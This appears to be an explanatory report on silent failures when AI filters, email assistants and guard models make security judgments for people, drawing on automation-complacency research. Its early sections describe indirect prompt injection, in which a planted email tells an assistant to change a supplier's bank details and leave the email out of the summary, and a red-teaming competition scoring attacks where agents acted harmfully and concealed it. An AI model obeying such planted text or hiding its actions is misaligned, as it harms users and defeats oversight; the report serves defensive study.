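# Silent failure when AI systems make security and trust judgments for people

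## What a silent failure is and how to count it

Email providers, browser makers and employers increasingly leave safety decisions to software. A spam filter sorts a message into the inbox or the junk folder before the recipient sees it. An assistant built on a language model can now read the mail, summarise it and act on it, and a second model can decide whether to allow the assistant's next action. Each of these systems is an AI intermediary, meaning software that makes a security or trust judgment in a person's place.

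All AI systems that make security judgments for people make mistakes. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous item or action that the system lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless one that it blocks. People tend to find out about false alarms because somebody is expecting the blocked item, such as an invoice, whereas a miss prompts no such complaint. A miss becomes a compromise if the attack succeeds against a person, an account or a system. A compromise is a silent failure if the AI system let it through or carried it out, and no sign of it reached a person who could act on it.

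Under that definition, a failure is still silent if the only sign of it is a log entry that nobody opens or a warning to an employee who has no power to stop a payment.

Designers of fault-tolerant computers use "silent failure" in an older sense, for a component that stops and delivers nothing. They often prefer this to a component that keeps producing nonsense. In the sense used here, an intermediary that fails silently keeps producing output, delivering a wrong verdict on time and in the usual form.

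### One email, four arrangements

Suppose a clerk in a firm's accounts department receives a phishing email, a message that impersonates a trusted sender to get money, passwords or access. The sender poses as a regular supplier, claims to have changed banks, and gives a new account number for the next invoice.

With no filter, the email reaches the clerk, who has to spot the fraud herself. She may notice that the sender's address is one letter off, or she may phone the supplier. If she suspects nothing, a colleague who countersigns payments may still catch it. Both can see the attack itself and any clues the attacker left in it.

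Now the firm installs a filter. If the filter blocks the email, the clerk never learns that there was an attack. If the filter misses it, the email looks like any other message in her inbox. She still has the full text, so she could notice everything she could have noticed before. But she sees far fewer attacks than she used to, and she cannot tell from a quiet inbox whether the filter is stopping every attack or she and the filter are missing the same ones. The company that runs the filter can now also notice a missed attack, since it may see the same message at many customers.

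In the third arrangement, the clerk has an assistant that reads the mail, handles routine requests and gives her a summary each morning. The attacker adds a paragraph to the email telling the assistant to update the supplier's bank details in the payment system and leave the email out of the summary. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. It is indirect because the attacker never converses with the assistant. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the email as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from those in a stranger's message. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),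 uses the term "agent hijacking" for this attack.

Someone who relies on an AI agent's summary can notice only the failures that the summary reveals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, that centred on this problem. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also gave the user a final reply with no trace of it. The other nine tested only the action or only the reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline. Most such assistants offer a history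 of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues judge these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

Finally, the firm adds a guard model, which checks whether another system's input or proposed action is safe. When the assistant proposes changing the supplier's bank details, the guard model approves or blocks the change. If it blocks the change and the clerk sees the reason, she learns of an attack that the summary would have hidden from her. A guard model can therefore make attacks more visible as well as rarer. If it approves the change, which is quite possible because accounts departments often change bank details, the money goes to the attacker and no person has read the email. At that moment, only someone reading the guard model's log could notice, if the firm has given anyone that job.

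### At the time, later or never

In all four arrangements, someone will eventually notice the fraud, perhaps a month late, because the real supplier hasn't been paid and will ask for its money. If the attacker had instead told the assistant to send a copy of every new contract to an outside address, nobody would be missing anything, and the firm might never find out.

It helps to separate three outcomes. Noticing at the time means noticing soon enough to prevent the harm. Noticing later means noticing after the compromise, when someone can still limit it by recalling a payment, resetting a password or warning others the same attacker has written to. In the third outcome, nobody ever notices the compromise.

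Email companies put much effort into catching threats after delivery. A filter can change its verdict on a delivered message and remove it from the inbox. Microsoft (2026), in its quarterly comparison of email security products, counts a threat as "missed" by a filtering gateway if the gateway did not detect it before delivery. It reports removals after delivery separately, as a "critical backstop". Removal can come too late if the recipient has already acted on the message. Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture*, a competitor's reply of sorts, reports that messages removed after delivery stay in the inbox for a median of nearly 42 minutes, which is long enough for someone to click on a link.

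A noticing rate means little without a deadline. A firm will get a lower rate if it counts only what its staff notice within an hour than if it counts everything they notice by the end of the quarter, even with the same staff and the same mail.

### Counting what nobody notices

Three quantities are enough for a first count. N is the number of attacks. The miss rate, m, is the share of dangerous items that a check lets through. The noticing rate, d, is the share of the compromises reaching a person that the person notices. For the purpose of the count, an attack becomes a compromise once it gets past the check, and a person who notices it stops it or repairs the damage. Then m of the N attacks get through, the person fails to notice a share 1 − d of those, and

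unnoticed compromises = N × m × (1 − d).

In this invented example, a firm without a filter receives 1,000 attacks. All of them reach the clerk, so m is 1. The clerk notices 70% and misses 300. The firm then installs a filter that stops 95% of attacks, so 50 out of 1,000 get through. The clerk now rarely meets an attack and has become less watchful, so they notice 40% of the 50 and miss 30.

The number of unnoticed compromises has fallen tenfold, to 30, but the share of attacks reaching the clerk that go unnoticed has doubled, from 30% to 60%. The total depends on all three quantities, while the unnoticed share is 1 − d, whatever the filter does. A seller of filters will naturally quote the tenfold fall, but the 60% is more useful to someone who has to find the remaining 30 compromises.

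For some people, the total number of unnoticed attacks also rises. Suppose a very careful clerk notices 98% of attacks when she has no filter, so that 20 of the 1,000 get past her. If she gets the same filter and her noticing falls to the same 40%, 30 attacks go unnoticed, and the firm suffers ten more compromises than when she worked alone. Experiments have to measure how far attention really falls, but *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) already treated apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes.

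The filter is certain to reduce unnoticed compromises only if it misses fewer than the person would alone. If d₀ is the person's noticing rate without the filter and d₁ is the rate with it, the filter reduces unnoticed compromises when m × (1 − d₁) is smaller than 1 − d₀. The ordinary clerk overlooks 30% unaided and the filter misses 5%, so even if she stopped looking altogether, there would be 50 unnoticed compromises instead of 300. The careful clerk overlooks only 2% unaided, less than the filter does, so it helps her only if she still notices more than 60% of what it lets through.

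The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed comes close to measuring the two factors. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models of late 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its final reply also passed the test for concealment. Multiplying the two gives the model's recorded success rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action much less often, and its replies concealed it in only about 24% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 0.5%.

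The two factors do not always improve together. Among Anthropic's three models, the more resistant the model was, the smaller the share of its failures that stayed hidden. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better overall than Nova 1 Premier, while a larger share of its harmful actions ended in a reply that did not reveal them (37.8% against 33.2%). The invented filter showed the same pattern of fewer failures but a larger hidden share. These figures do not measure how often users would notice a failure, because automated judges scored the replies and no actual users tried to spot anything. The attackers also saw the whole conversation in advance, which few real attackers can do.

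### Why the recorded miss rate is too low

A company that runs an email filter would like to know m. It can count the attacks the filter blocked, since they are in quarantine. The misses are harder to count because the filter classified them as ordinary mail. The company learns of a miss only when a person or a later scan finds it.

In the invented example, the filter blocked 950 attacks, and the ordinary clerk noticed and reported 20 more. The company therefore knows of 970 attacks and 20 misses, and it records a miss rate of about 2%. The true rate is 5%, because the 30 attacks that nobody noticed are missing from both the company's count of misses and its count of attacks. In the table, the filter stays the same and only how much the clerk notices changes.

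| Noticing rate | Misses on record | Recorded miss rate | True miss rate | Unnoticed compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 4.0% | 5% | 10 |
| 40% | 20 | 2.1% | 5% | 30 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 45 |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 5% | 50 |

The recorded figure gets better as the firm's real position gets worse. In the bottom row, nobody at the firm reads the mail any more, perhaps because an assistant does it, and the filter has a perfect record. Conversely, when a firm trains its staff to spot phishing, its filter will appear to get worse.

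Microsoft acknowledges this in the documentation for the dashboard that shows customers how well its own filter, Defender for Office 365, performs. The dashboard divides malicious messages into those that the filter detected before delivery, those that it removed afterwards and those that it lists as "Uncaught". A message is listed as "Uncaught" only after it has been identified, for instance by an administrator who reports it or another vendor's product that deletes it. False negatives that Microsoft has not detected are left out of the calculation unless somebody submits them. The documentation includes a query that customers can use to reproduce the figures. This query has a deadline of the kind described above, because it only looks for removals and reports up to seven days after the end of the period.

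Published miss rates can be very small. Redmond Magazine (2025) reported that Microsoft's benchmark for all its Defender for Office 365 customers was a miss rate of 0.003% for malicious email. If that rate was calculated by the same rule, it is a lower limit on the true rate and doesn't show how much higher the true rate is. The choice of denominator can also shrink a rate. If the 1,000 invented attacks arrived among a million messages, the filter's 50 misses would be 5% of the attacks and 0.005% of the mail.

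Companies also look for missed attacks themselves. In an older post on how it measures its filters, Microsoft describes rescanning attachments for seven days after delivery and having analysts look for suspicious delivery patterns. When it finds a malicious file, it searches past mail for copies with the same digital fingerprint. It does much the same for phishing, using web addresses and features of the message. One recipient's report can therefore reveal many other misses. This works best on attacks sent in bulk. An email written for a single clerk has few or no copies, so it is hard to find by searching from a known case.

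The table also assumed that the clerk reports whatever she notices, and most people do not. *From Victims to Defenders* (Sun, Kokulu and colleagues, 2024) cites a phishing test in which 93% of employees failed to report the emails they encountered. Some of them must have been fooled and others will have recognised the email and deleted it, but the operator counts neither group. If the clerk's firm reported only 7% of the 50 misses, three or four would reach the record and the miss rate would appear as roughly 0.4%. In the paper's own experiment, people preparing to report phishing were discouraged mainly by the expectation of poor feedback or no clear result. That expectation was reasonable. When the researchers put up imitation phishing sites and reported them to the companies concerned, nobody ever visited or scanned 28.5% of the sites, and only 13.9% ended up blocked.

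Running a second filter on the same mail gives some idea of what is missing from the first filter's record. Proofpoint compared its verdicts with Microsoft's in 696 customer assessments between July 2025 and April 2026 and found that, for the median customer, 27.1% of the threats Proofpoint blocked had bypassed Microsoft's filter. Proofpoint sells the competing product and decided what counted as a threat, so the percentage is weak evidence about the quality of Microsoft's filter. It also has a different denominator from the 0.003%, so the two can't be compared directly. More usefully, Proofpoint describes attackers abusing a feature meant for office printers to send users malicious mail that the filter neither scored nor logged. Any rate computed from the filter's log omits such mail. Proofpoint's figure for itself, about one false negative in every five million messages, is similarly limited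 because it can include only the false negatives Proofpoint has learned of.

The definition of a "missed" threat can also change between reports from the same company. In its first benchmark report, from July 2025, Microsoft gave rival gateways credit for threats they removed shortly after delivery, but held its own filter to a stricter standard without that credit. By June 2026, its stated definition of a miss for gateways was failure to detect a threat before delivery, with no mention of later removal. Either definition is defensible, but a reader who compares the two reports without checking the definitions could mistake a change in definition for a change in the filters.

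### Where the formula needs care

The formula treats N and m as fixed, but attackers change both. A filter that stops 95% of attacks gives attackers a reason to send more, and at ten times the volume, the ordinary clerk's firm is back to 300 unnoticed compromises. In the competition, successful attacks on every model rose roughly in step with the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. Attackers can also raise m directly. CAISI notes that real adversaries "tailor their techniques to particular targets and defenses", so a miss rate measured on last year's attacks is a poor guide to this year's.

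The formula is exact if d, the noticing rate, is the share noticed among the attacks that passed the filter. These are not a random sample of all attacks, because they were convincing enough to pass. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 900 of the 1,000 attacks are crude and 100 are well made, and that the clerk notices 75% of the crude ones and 25% of the well-made ones. She would then notice 700 of the 1,000, the same 70% as before. Now suppose the filter passes 15 crude attacks and 35 well-made ones. If the clerk is just as attentive as before, she will notice 20 of these 50, so her noticing rate falls from 70% to 40%.

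A fall in the noticing rate therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. But the number of unnoticed attacks can rise only if attention declines, because a filter by itself can only remove attacks. The careful clerk, who missed 20 attacks unaided, could miss 30 with the filter only by overlooking at least ten that she would once have caught.

The last difficulty is that checks can fail together. Suppose that 5% of attacks deceive the clerk's assistant and that the guard model misses 5% of dangerous actions. If the two fail independently, two or three of 1,000 attacks get past both. If every attack that deceives the assistant also deceives the guard model, 50 do. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002) studied the same problem in medicine in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, where a person looks for cancer on X-ray films with the help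 of a computer-based tool. They modelled the person and the tool as one system and concentrated on how far their failures coincide, because separate failure rates do not determine how often both miss the same tumour.

Different language models probably fall for some of the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 44% to 81% of tries against each of the rest, although no model had failed on more than 8.5% of attempts in the competition itself. Part of that gap arises because these attacks were already proven, while most attempts in a competition are ineffective. But none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, worked on Opus. An attack that gets past a strong check is therefore unusually likely to get past a weaker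 one placed behind it. The researchers tested the models as assistants, not as guards, so the overlap between an assistant and a guard model, or between a guard model and a person, needs to be measured separately.

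## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

In the invented accounts department, the clerk noticed 70% of attacks when she had no filter, but only 40% of the attacks that got past one. Psychologists first studied this kind of decline in pilots and plant operators who supervised automatic systems. They distinguished two habits. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that usually works. Automation bias is following an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence oneself.

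Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a task because human operators are slow and make mistakes, but still rely on those operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators also get worse at taking over, because their skills fade without use and they have a poor sense of the plant's current state when they haven't been running it.

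Bainbridge pointed out that a designer can add an alarm to help the person watching an automated system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. This closely fits a guard model, which is an alarm placed over an assistant. If a computer took over a decision because it can weigh more information than a person, the person watching can't retrace the decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may require the most spending on training.

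### The founding experiments

Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how consistent reliability affects people's monitoring of automation, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the system missed. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants the system always caught 14 of them, for some it always caught 9, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

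People using the steady system caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people using the alternating one caught about 82%. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the missed malfunctions with either system. So people could see the malfunctions, and the steady system made them less watchful only when other work competed for their attention. Reports from real flights fit this. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task.

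In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied what people do when an aid is silent and when it gives bad advice. Students did a simulated flight task. Some had only the gauges, which were always right. Others also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and which was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid facing the same events. The researchers called failing to respond because the aid was silent an error of omission. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, which is an error of commission.

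Professional pilots did much the same in an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998). The simulator gave a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, and about two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Such false memories matter to anyone who investigates a compromise by asking the person involved what they checked.

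The two kinds of error are harder to separate in an inbox than in a cockpit. A cockpit aid that gives no alert has given no information, but many people assume that if an email arrives without a warning, the filter has checked it and found it safe. A clerk who pays a fraudulent invoice may have failed to check it because nothing prompted her to, or she may have treated the lack of a warning as advice that the email was safe.

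The difference affects how badly people do when an automated system first fails. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. A control group worked unaided. The others used an aid that gave correct diagnoses for several trials, then unexpectedly disappeared for one group and gave a wrong diagnosis to another. People whose aid disappeared became slower and somewhat less accurate. Accuracy fell much more among people given the wrong diagnosis.

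Earlier experiments had often confounded the type of error with how much people expected it, so this comparison is cleaner than most. Its result is also a bad sign for the clerk who relies on the filter. Users can see when an aid disappears, but a filter that misses an attack delivers the message as usual, which is closer to a wrong diagnosis than to a missing one. Wickens and colleagues recommend that decision aids show lower confidence when conditions are uncertain, which would give the user a reason to check. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree that helps while it stands but does more damage when it falls the taller it is.

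### A model of where attention goes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and argued that the two habits overlap and that attention is central to both. Their model begins with a person's readiness to rely on a system, which grows when the system is reliable and consistent. This readiness also depends partly on temperament. In a study of 40 students that Gawron reviews, those who scored high on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on automation were worse at catching an automated system's failures.

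Whether that readiness leads to less checking depends on what else the person has to do. When manual tasks compete for attention, people shift their attention away from the raw information behind the automation, such as the engine gauges or the full text of an email. Some never look at that information, and others look without taking it in, so a record of where someone looked does not prove that they checked.

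As long as the automation is right, failing to check it does no harm and frees time for other work. The person repeatedly sees that checking was unnecessary, and so checks less the next time. When the automation is wrong, not checking leads to an error of omission or commission. If the person notices the error, they usually trust the system less and start checking again. But Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

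In this model, a person corrects their reliance on automation only after noticing a failure. If the filter lets through a fraud that the clerk never discovers, the filter seems to her to have worked, and she becomes a little less likely to notice the next failure.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals, and judged that training and instructions cannot prevent it. These findings rule out the simplest remedy, telling employees to stay alert. It is less clear that every kind of training fails, and some researchers have tried deliberately exposing trainees to automation failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but notes that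 its strength and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

### When attacks become rare

A filter also removes most of the attacks a person would otherwise see. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a search task modelled on airport baggage screening. Participants missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did.

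Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested whether the same thing happens with email. Participants in a simulated clerical job handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a roughly logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. The researchers called this a "prevalence paradox", meaning that as automation removes attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain. They also considered whether an attacker could cause this deliberately by sending attacks rarely enough to dull the target's attention.

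The experiment was small, with 33 students according to *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky. At a rate of 1%, 300 emails contain three attacks, so one mistake changed a student's score by a third. If the students were divided evenly among the three rates, the 1% group saw about 33 attacks in total.

A later master's thesis at San José State University, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), did not find the effect. The study used real emails, and more of them, and randomly assigned people to phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% or 20%. The groups did not differ significantly in how many phishing emails they missed or in how well they told phishing from ordinary mail.

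Wei's emails were more realistic, which is a strength of the thesis. But finding no significant difference is weak evidence that none exists, particularly when one group sees so few attacks. Wei also did not account for participants' fluency in English, which may have made the comparison less precise.

Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, offer partial support for Sawyer and Hancock. In the second of three experiments, people became worse at telling phishing from legitimate email when phishing was rare. But participants in all three experiments detected phishing at close to chance levels, and were overconfident about their ability to do so. People who can barely recognise phishing even when it is common have little room to get worse, so an experiment with difficult emails could easily miss a prevalence effect. The effect also appears in other skilled judgments. In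 *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, forensic science trainees and novices missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when they made up half the cases. The trainees missed about as many as the novices.

The evidence, on balance, favours a real effect in email, but nobody has a good estimate of its size at the phishing rates people meet in daily life. Those rates are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a phishing experiment that used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, lists this as a limitation and explains that realistic rates would require people to judge far more messages. If one email in a thousand were an attack, a participant would have to read about 10,000 emails to meet ten attacks.

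People could miss rare attacks for two different reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose each email gives a reader some degree of suspicion, which varies around an average of 0 for harmless emails and 2 for phishing, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the two averages is the reader's sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell the two kinds apart. Her criterion is the level of suspicion at which she calls an email phishing. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and counts a false alarm as no better or worse than a miss, her best criterion is

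criterion = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / p),

where p is the share of emails that are phishing. When p is 20%, the best criterion is about 1.7 and she misses 38% of the phishing. When p is 1%, it rises to about 3.3 and she misses 90%. Her eyesight and knowledge are unchanged. She has only become more reluctant to accuse an email, because nearly all of her accusations would now be wrong.

That reluctance is a mistake if misses are worse than false alarms. If she counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, her best criterion when 1% of emails are phishing falls back to 1, and she misses 16% of the phishing emails. A firm could therefore correct a shifted criterion by making it easy to raise a doubt. That would help much less with a fall in sensitivity like the one Sarno and Neider measured, because a reader who can't tell the emails apart will raise doubts about the wrong ones. Practice may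 help with sensitivity. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* that people who met phishing more often during training became more sensitive to it.

### When checking less is the right decision

The ideal reader in that example misses nine attacks in ten while doing exactly what she set out to do. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki's *Attention and Complacency* (2000) raised a similar objection to the research on complacency. Attention is limited, and a person who uses it on a system that almost never fails has less for everything else. An ideal monitor would look at a reliable system only occasionally, and would therefore miss some failures. On their view, a missed failure does not show complacency. To show that, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have looked and establish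 that the person looked less often.

The aviation definition of complacency that Gawron quotes has the same difficulty. It describes a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", so someone has to decide which assumptions are justified.

For the clerk, the calculation is short. Let q be the chance that a delivered message is an attack, s the chance that she spots the attack if she checks, L the loss if the attack succeeds, and c the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile if

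q × s × L > c.

Suppose the firm receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are attacks. A check takes 50 cents' worth of her time and catches 70% of attacks, and a successful attack costs $500. Without a filter, q is 1%, so each check prevents $3.50 of expected loss and she should check everything. With a filter that stops 95% of attacks, 50 remain among 99,050 messages, and each check prevents only about 18 cents of expected loss. Checking every message would cost about $49,500 and save $17,500, so the firm is better off if she stops checking, even though 50 compromises then go unnoticed.

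Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the stakes. At these rates, it pays for itself once a successful attack would cost more than about $1,400. A sensible clerk would therefore leave most of her mail unchecked but still phone the supplier about any change of bank details, and she would be complacent if she skipped that call too.

There is also evidence that relying on a good tool can be wise. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, describes a 2021 study by Chen, Zahedi and colleagues in which people who relied more on tools that detect phishing websites were better at avoiding those sites. Someone who detects phishing at close to chance would do better by relying on a decent detector.

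The objection applies to some of the founding results more than others. The participants Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested also had to steer and manage fuel, and may reasonably have focused on those tasks, so their misses alone cannot show that they were complacent. That explanation fits the false engine fire less well, because shutting down an engine in flight is a serious step and the pilots needed only to glance at the instruments in front of them to find that the warning was wrong. A convincing demonstration of complacency would record what people check as well as what they miss. It would also vary the stakes and the system's reliability to test whether people check more when checking is more useful.

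The objection also assumes that people know roughly how reliable the system is. A pilot who misses a real malfunction will usually find out. But the clerk estimates q from the attacks she has discovered, and that count omits the filter's silent failures for the same reason the operator's records do. She can reason correctly from her evidence and still check too little, because the evidence makes the filter look more reliable than it is. She may also have too little incentive to check, since she spends the time while her employer bears most of the loss.

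### A coding agent with hidden defects

Few experiments have tested how well people supervise AI agents that do whole tasks for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent gave each person correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code had an obvious fault, the automatic checks failed, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code broke a requirement but passed the checks, which the instructions had said covered only basic functionality. The researchers called this a silent defect. It differs from a silent failure as this report uses the term, because participants had the code and could find the fault by reading or testing it.

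Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, their average confidence was almost as high when they missed the defect (4.12) as when they fixed it (4.30).

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the agent's code beyond what was required, but many of these extra checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Participants could reveal this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, but not by rerunning the example. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in five of those they misread it.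 One participant explained, "I ran the test cases and pre-merge check", and assumed the code was correct because both passed.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Performance also rose from 28% to 51% between rounds, after participants saw how their first solutions had done. They may have learned from the results or just become used to the tasks. If the results did help, people would normally lack that help, because they don't find out that a silent failure has happened.

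The study does not show that the agent made people worse at finding faults, because nobody wrote the same code without it, and programmers overlook edge cases in their own work too. Its 39% figure also depends heavily on the choice of faults. Participants caught the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases, but a defect in merging class times in only 1 of 12. The figures do not include a comparable catch rate for the obvious defects.

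The confidence ratings suggest that many participants misjudged how much their checks could reveal, so a rational choice to save attention probably doesn't fully explain the missed defects. Someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result, but these participants were mostly sure. Some did save effort deliberately, and one said that the tasks "felt low stakes". Careful checking also took time. People who found a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for people who missed it. Experience with AI agents did not help, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven members.

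### What carries over to security

The attention model probably carries over best. Complacency appears when people have other work to do, as office workers reading email do, and a modern email filter is far more consistent than the system in the 1993 experiment. People answering repeated permission prompts face similar conditions. The coding experiment also suggests that a passed check can reassure someone who has not asked what it covers. An email can pass a scan for malicious attachments but contain a false bank account number, just as code can pass its tests without handling refunds.

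The numbers from these experiments do not carry over to everyday work. Even the better system in the 1993 experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas a clerk with a good filter may go weeks without meeting an attack. No experiment has run long enough to measure whether she is even less watchful than those participants. Laboratory participants also know that they are taking part in a study. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, the researchers told people the aims beforehand and set no time limit, and they acknowledge that both choices probably made people more careful than usual.

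An attack, unlike an engine failure, is deliberate. An attacker can design a message to pass the filter and look ordinary to the person behind it, and can wait to send it until that person is busy. The pilots also had independent, accurate instruments, which many users of AI intermediaries lack. Greater vigilance would not help a clerk who gets only her AI assistant's summary unless she opened the original.

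Researchers can test security staff by planting errors in an AI system's verdicts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes such a trial, in which 167 security analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails drawn from a pool that Microsoft employees had reported. In each queue, the researchers included one malicious email for which they had changed the AI agent's verdict to harmless and substituted a plausible justification. A control group of 52 analysts worked without any reference to AI, a comparison the coding study lacked. Five of the 25 emails were malicious, so attacks were as common as in Sawyer and Hancock's easiest condition. In ordinary use, the product closes the emails it judges harmless to save analysts time, so even a careful analyst would never see a miss like the planted one.

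## Email filters, email assistants and trust labels

People can be vigilant only about the mail their filter lets through. The filter scores each message on how likely it is to be malicious and compares the score with a threshold. The evidence includes the sender's past behaviour, the wording, the destinations of any links, and whether the message really came from the domain in the sender's address. Each piece of evidence raises or lowers the score depending on how common it is in malicious mail compared with ordinary mail.

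Suppose that one in 100 of the emails sent to the clerk's firm is an attack, odds of 1 to 99. An email asks her to pay a supplier into a new account, and such requests are 20 times as common in attacks as in ordinary mail, so the odds rise to 20 to 99. If the sender's domain is only a few days old, and new domains are 30 times as common in attacks, the odds rise to 600 to 99, a probability of about 86%. But if the attacker has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, the email comes from a domain from which the firm has received mail for years. If such familiar domains are 50 times as common in honest mail, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.4%, and the filter will deliver the message.

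Multiplying the odds like this treats the pieces of evidence as independent, which they rarely are. The programmer Paul Graham popularized the method in his essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), which proposed scoring a message by its 15 most telling words. Newer filters use machine learning to weigh many more signals together, but they still have to turn the result into a decision.

*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a real attack sent from a Microsoft 365 business account that had probably been hijacked. The email contained a fake purchase order. It passed all three standard checks on its origin, and Microsoft's filter gave it a spam score of 1, while Microsoft treats mail as spam at 5 or higher. The message was short and businesslike, and the dangerous link was inside an attached Word document.

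### Where to put the threshold

No threshold separates attacks from harmless mail perfectly, because some attacks score lower than some harmless messages. The table uses an invented firm that receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are attacks. Scores average 0 for harmless mail and 4 for attacks, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

| Threshold | Harmless messages blocked | Attacks delivered |
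|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2,252 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 615 | 67 |
| 3.0 | 134 | 159 |
| 3.5 | 23 | 309 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 spares about 2,100 harmless messages and lets in 136 more attacks. With any given filter, fewer false alarms mean more misses, but a better filter can reduce both errors by moving the two averages further apart.

Operators have good reasons to accept some misses. Graham thought that for most people, losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving spam. Virus Bulletin, the British testing organisation that published Răileanu and Luca's review, applies a similar preference when it scores products, taking the percentage of spam caught and subtracting five times the percentage of legitimate mail blocked. The May 2026 test used about 98,000 spam messages and fewer than 1,200 legitimate ones, so blocking one legitimate message lowered a product's score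 as much as missing about 410 spam messages. A company that wants a good score is therefore better off setting a high threshold for blocking mail.

### What recent miss rates measure

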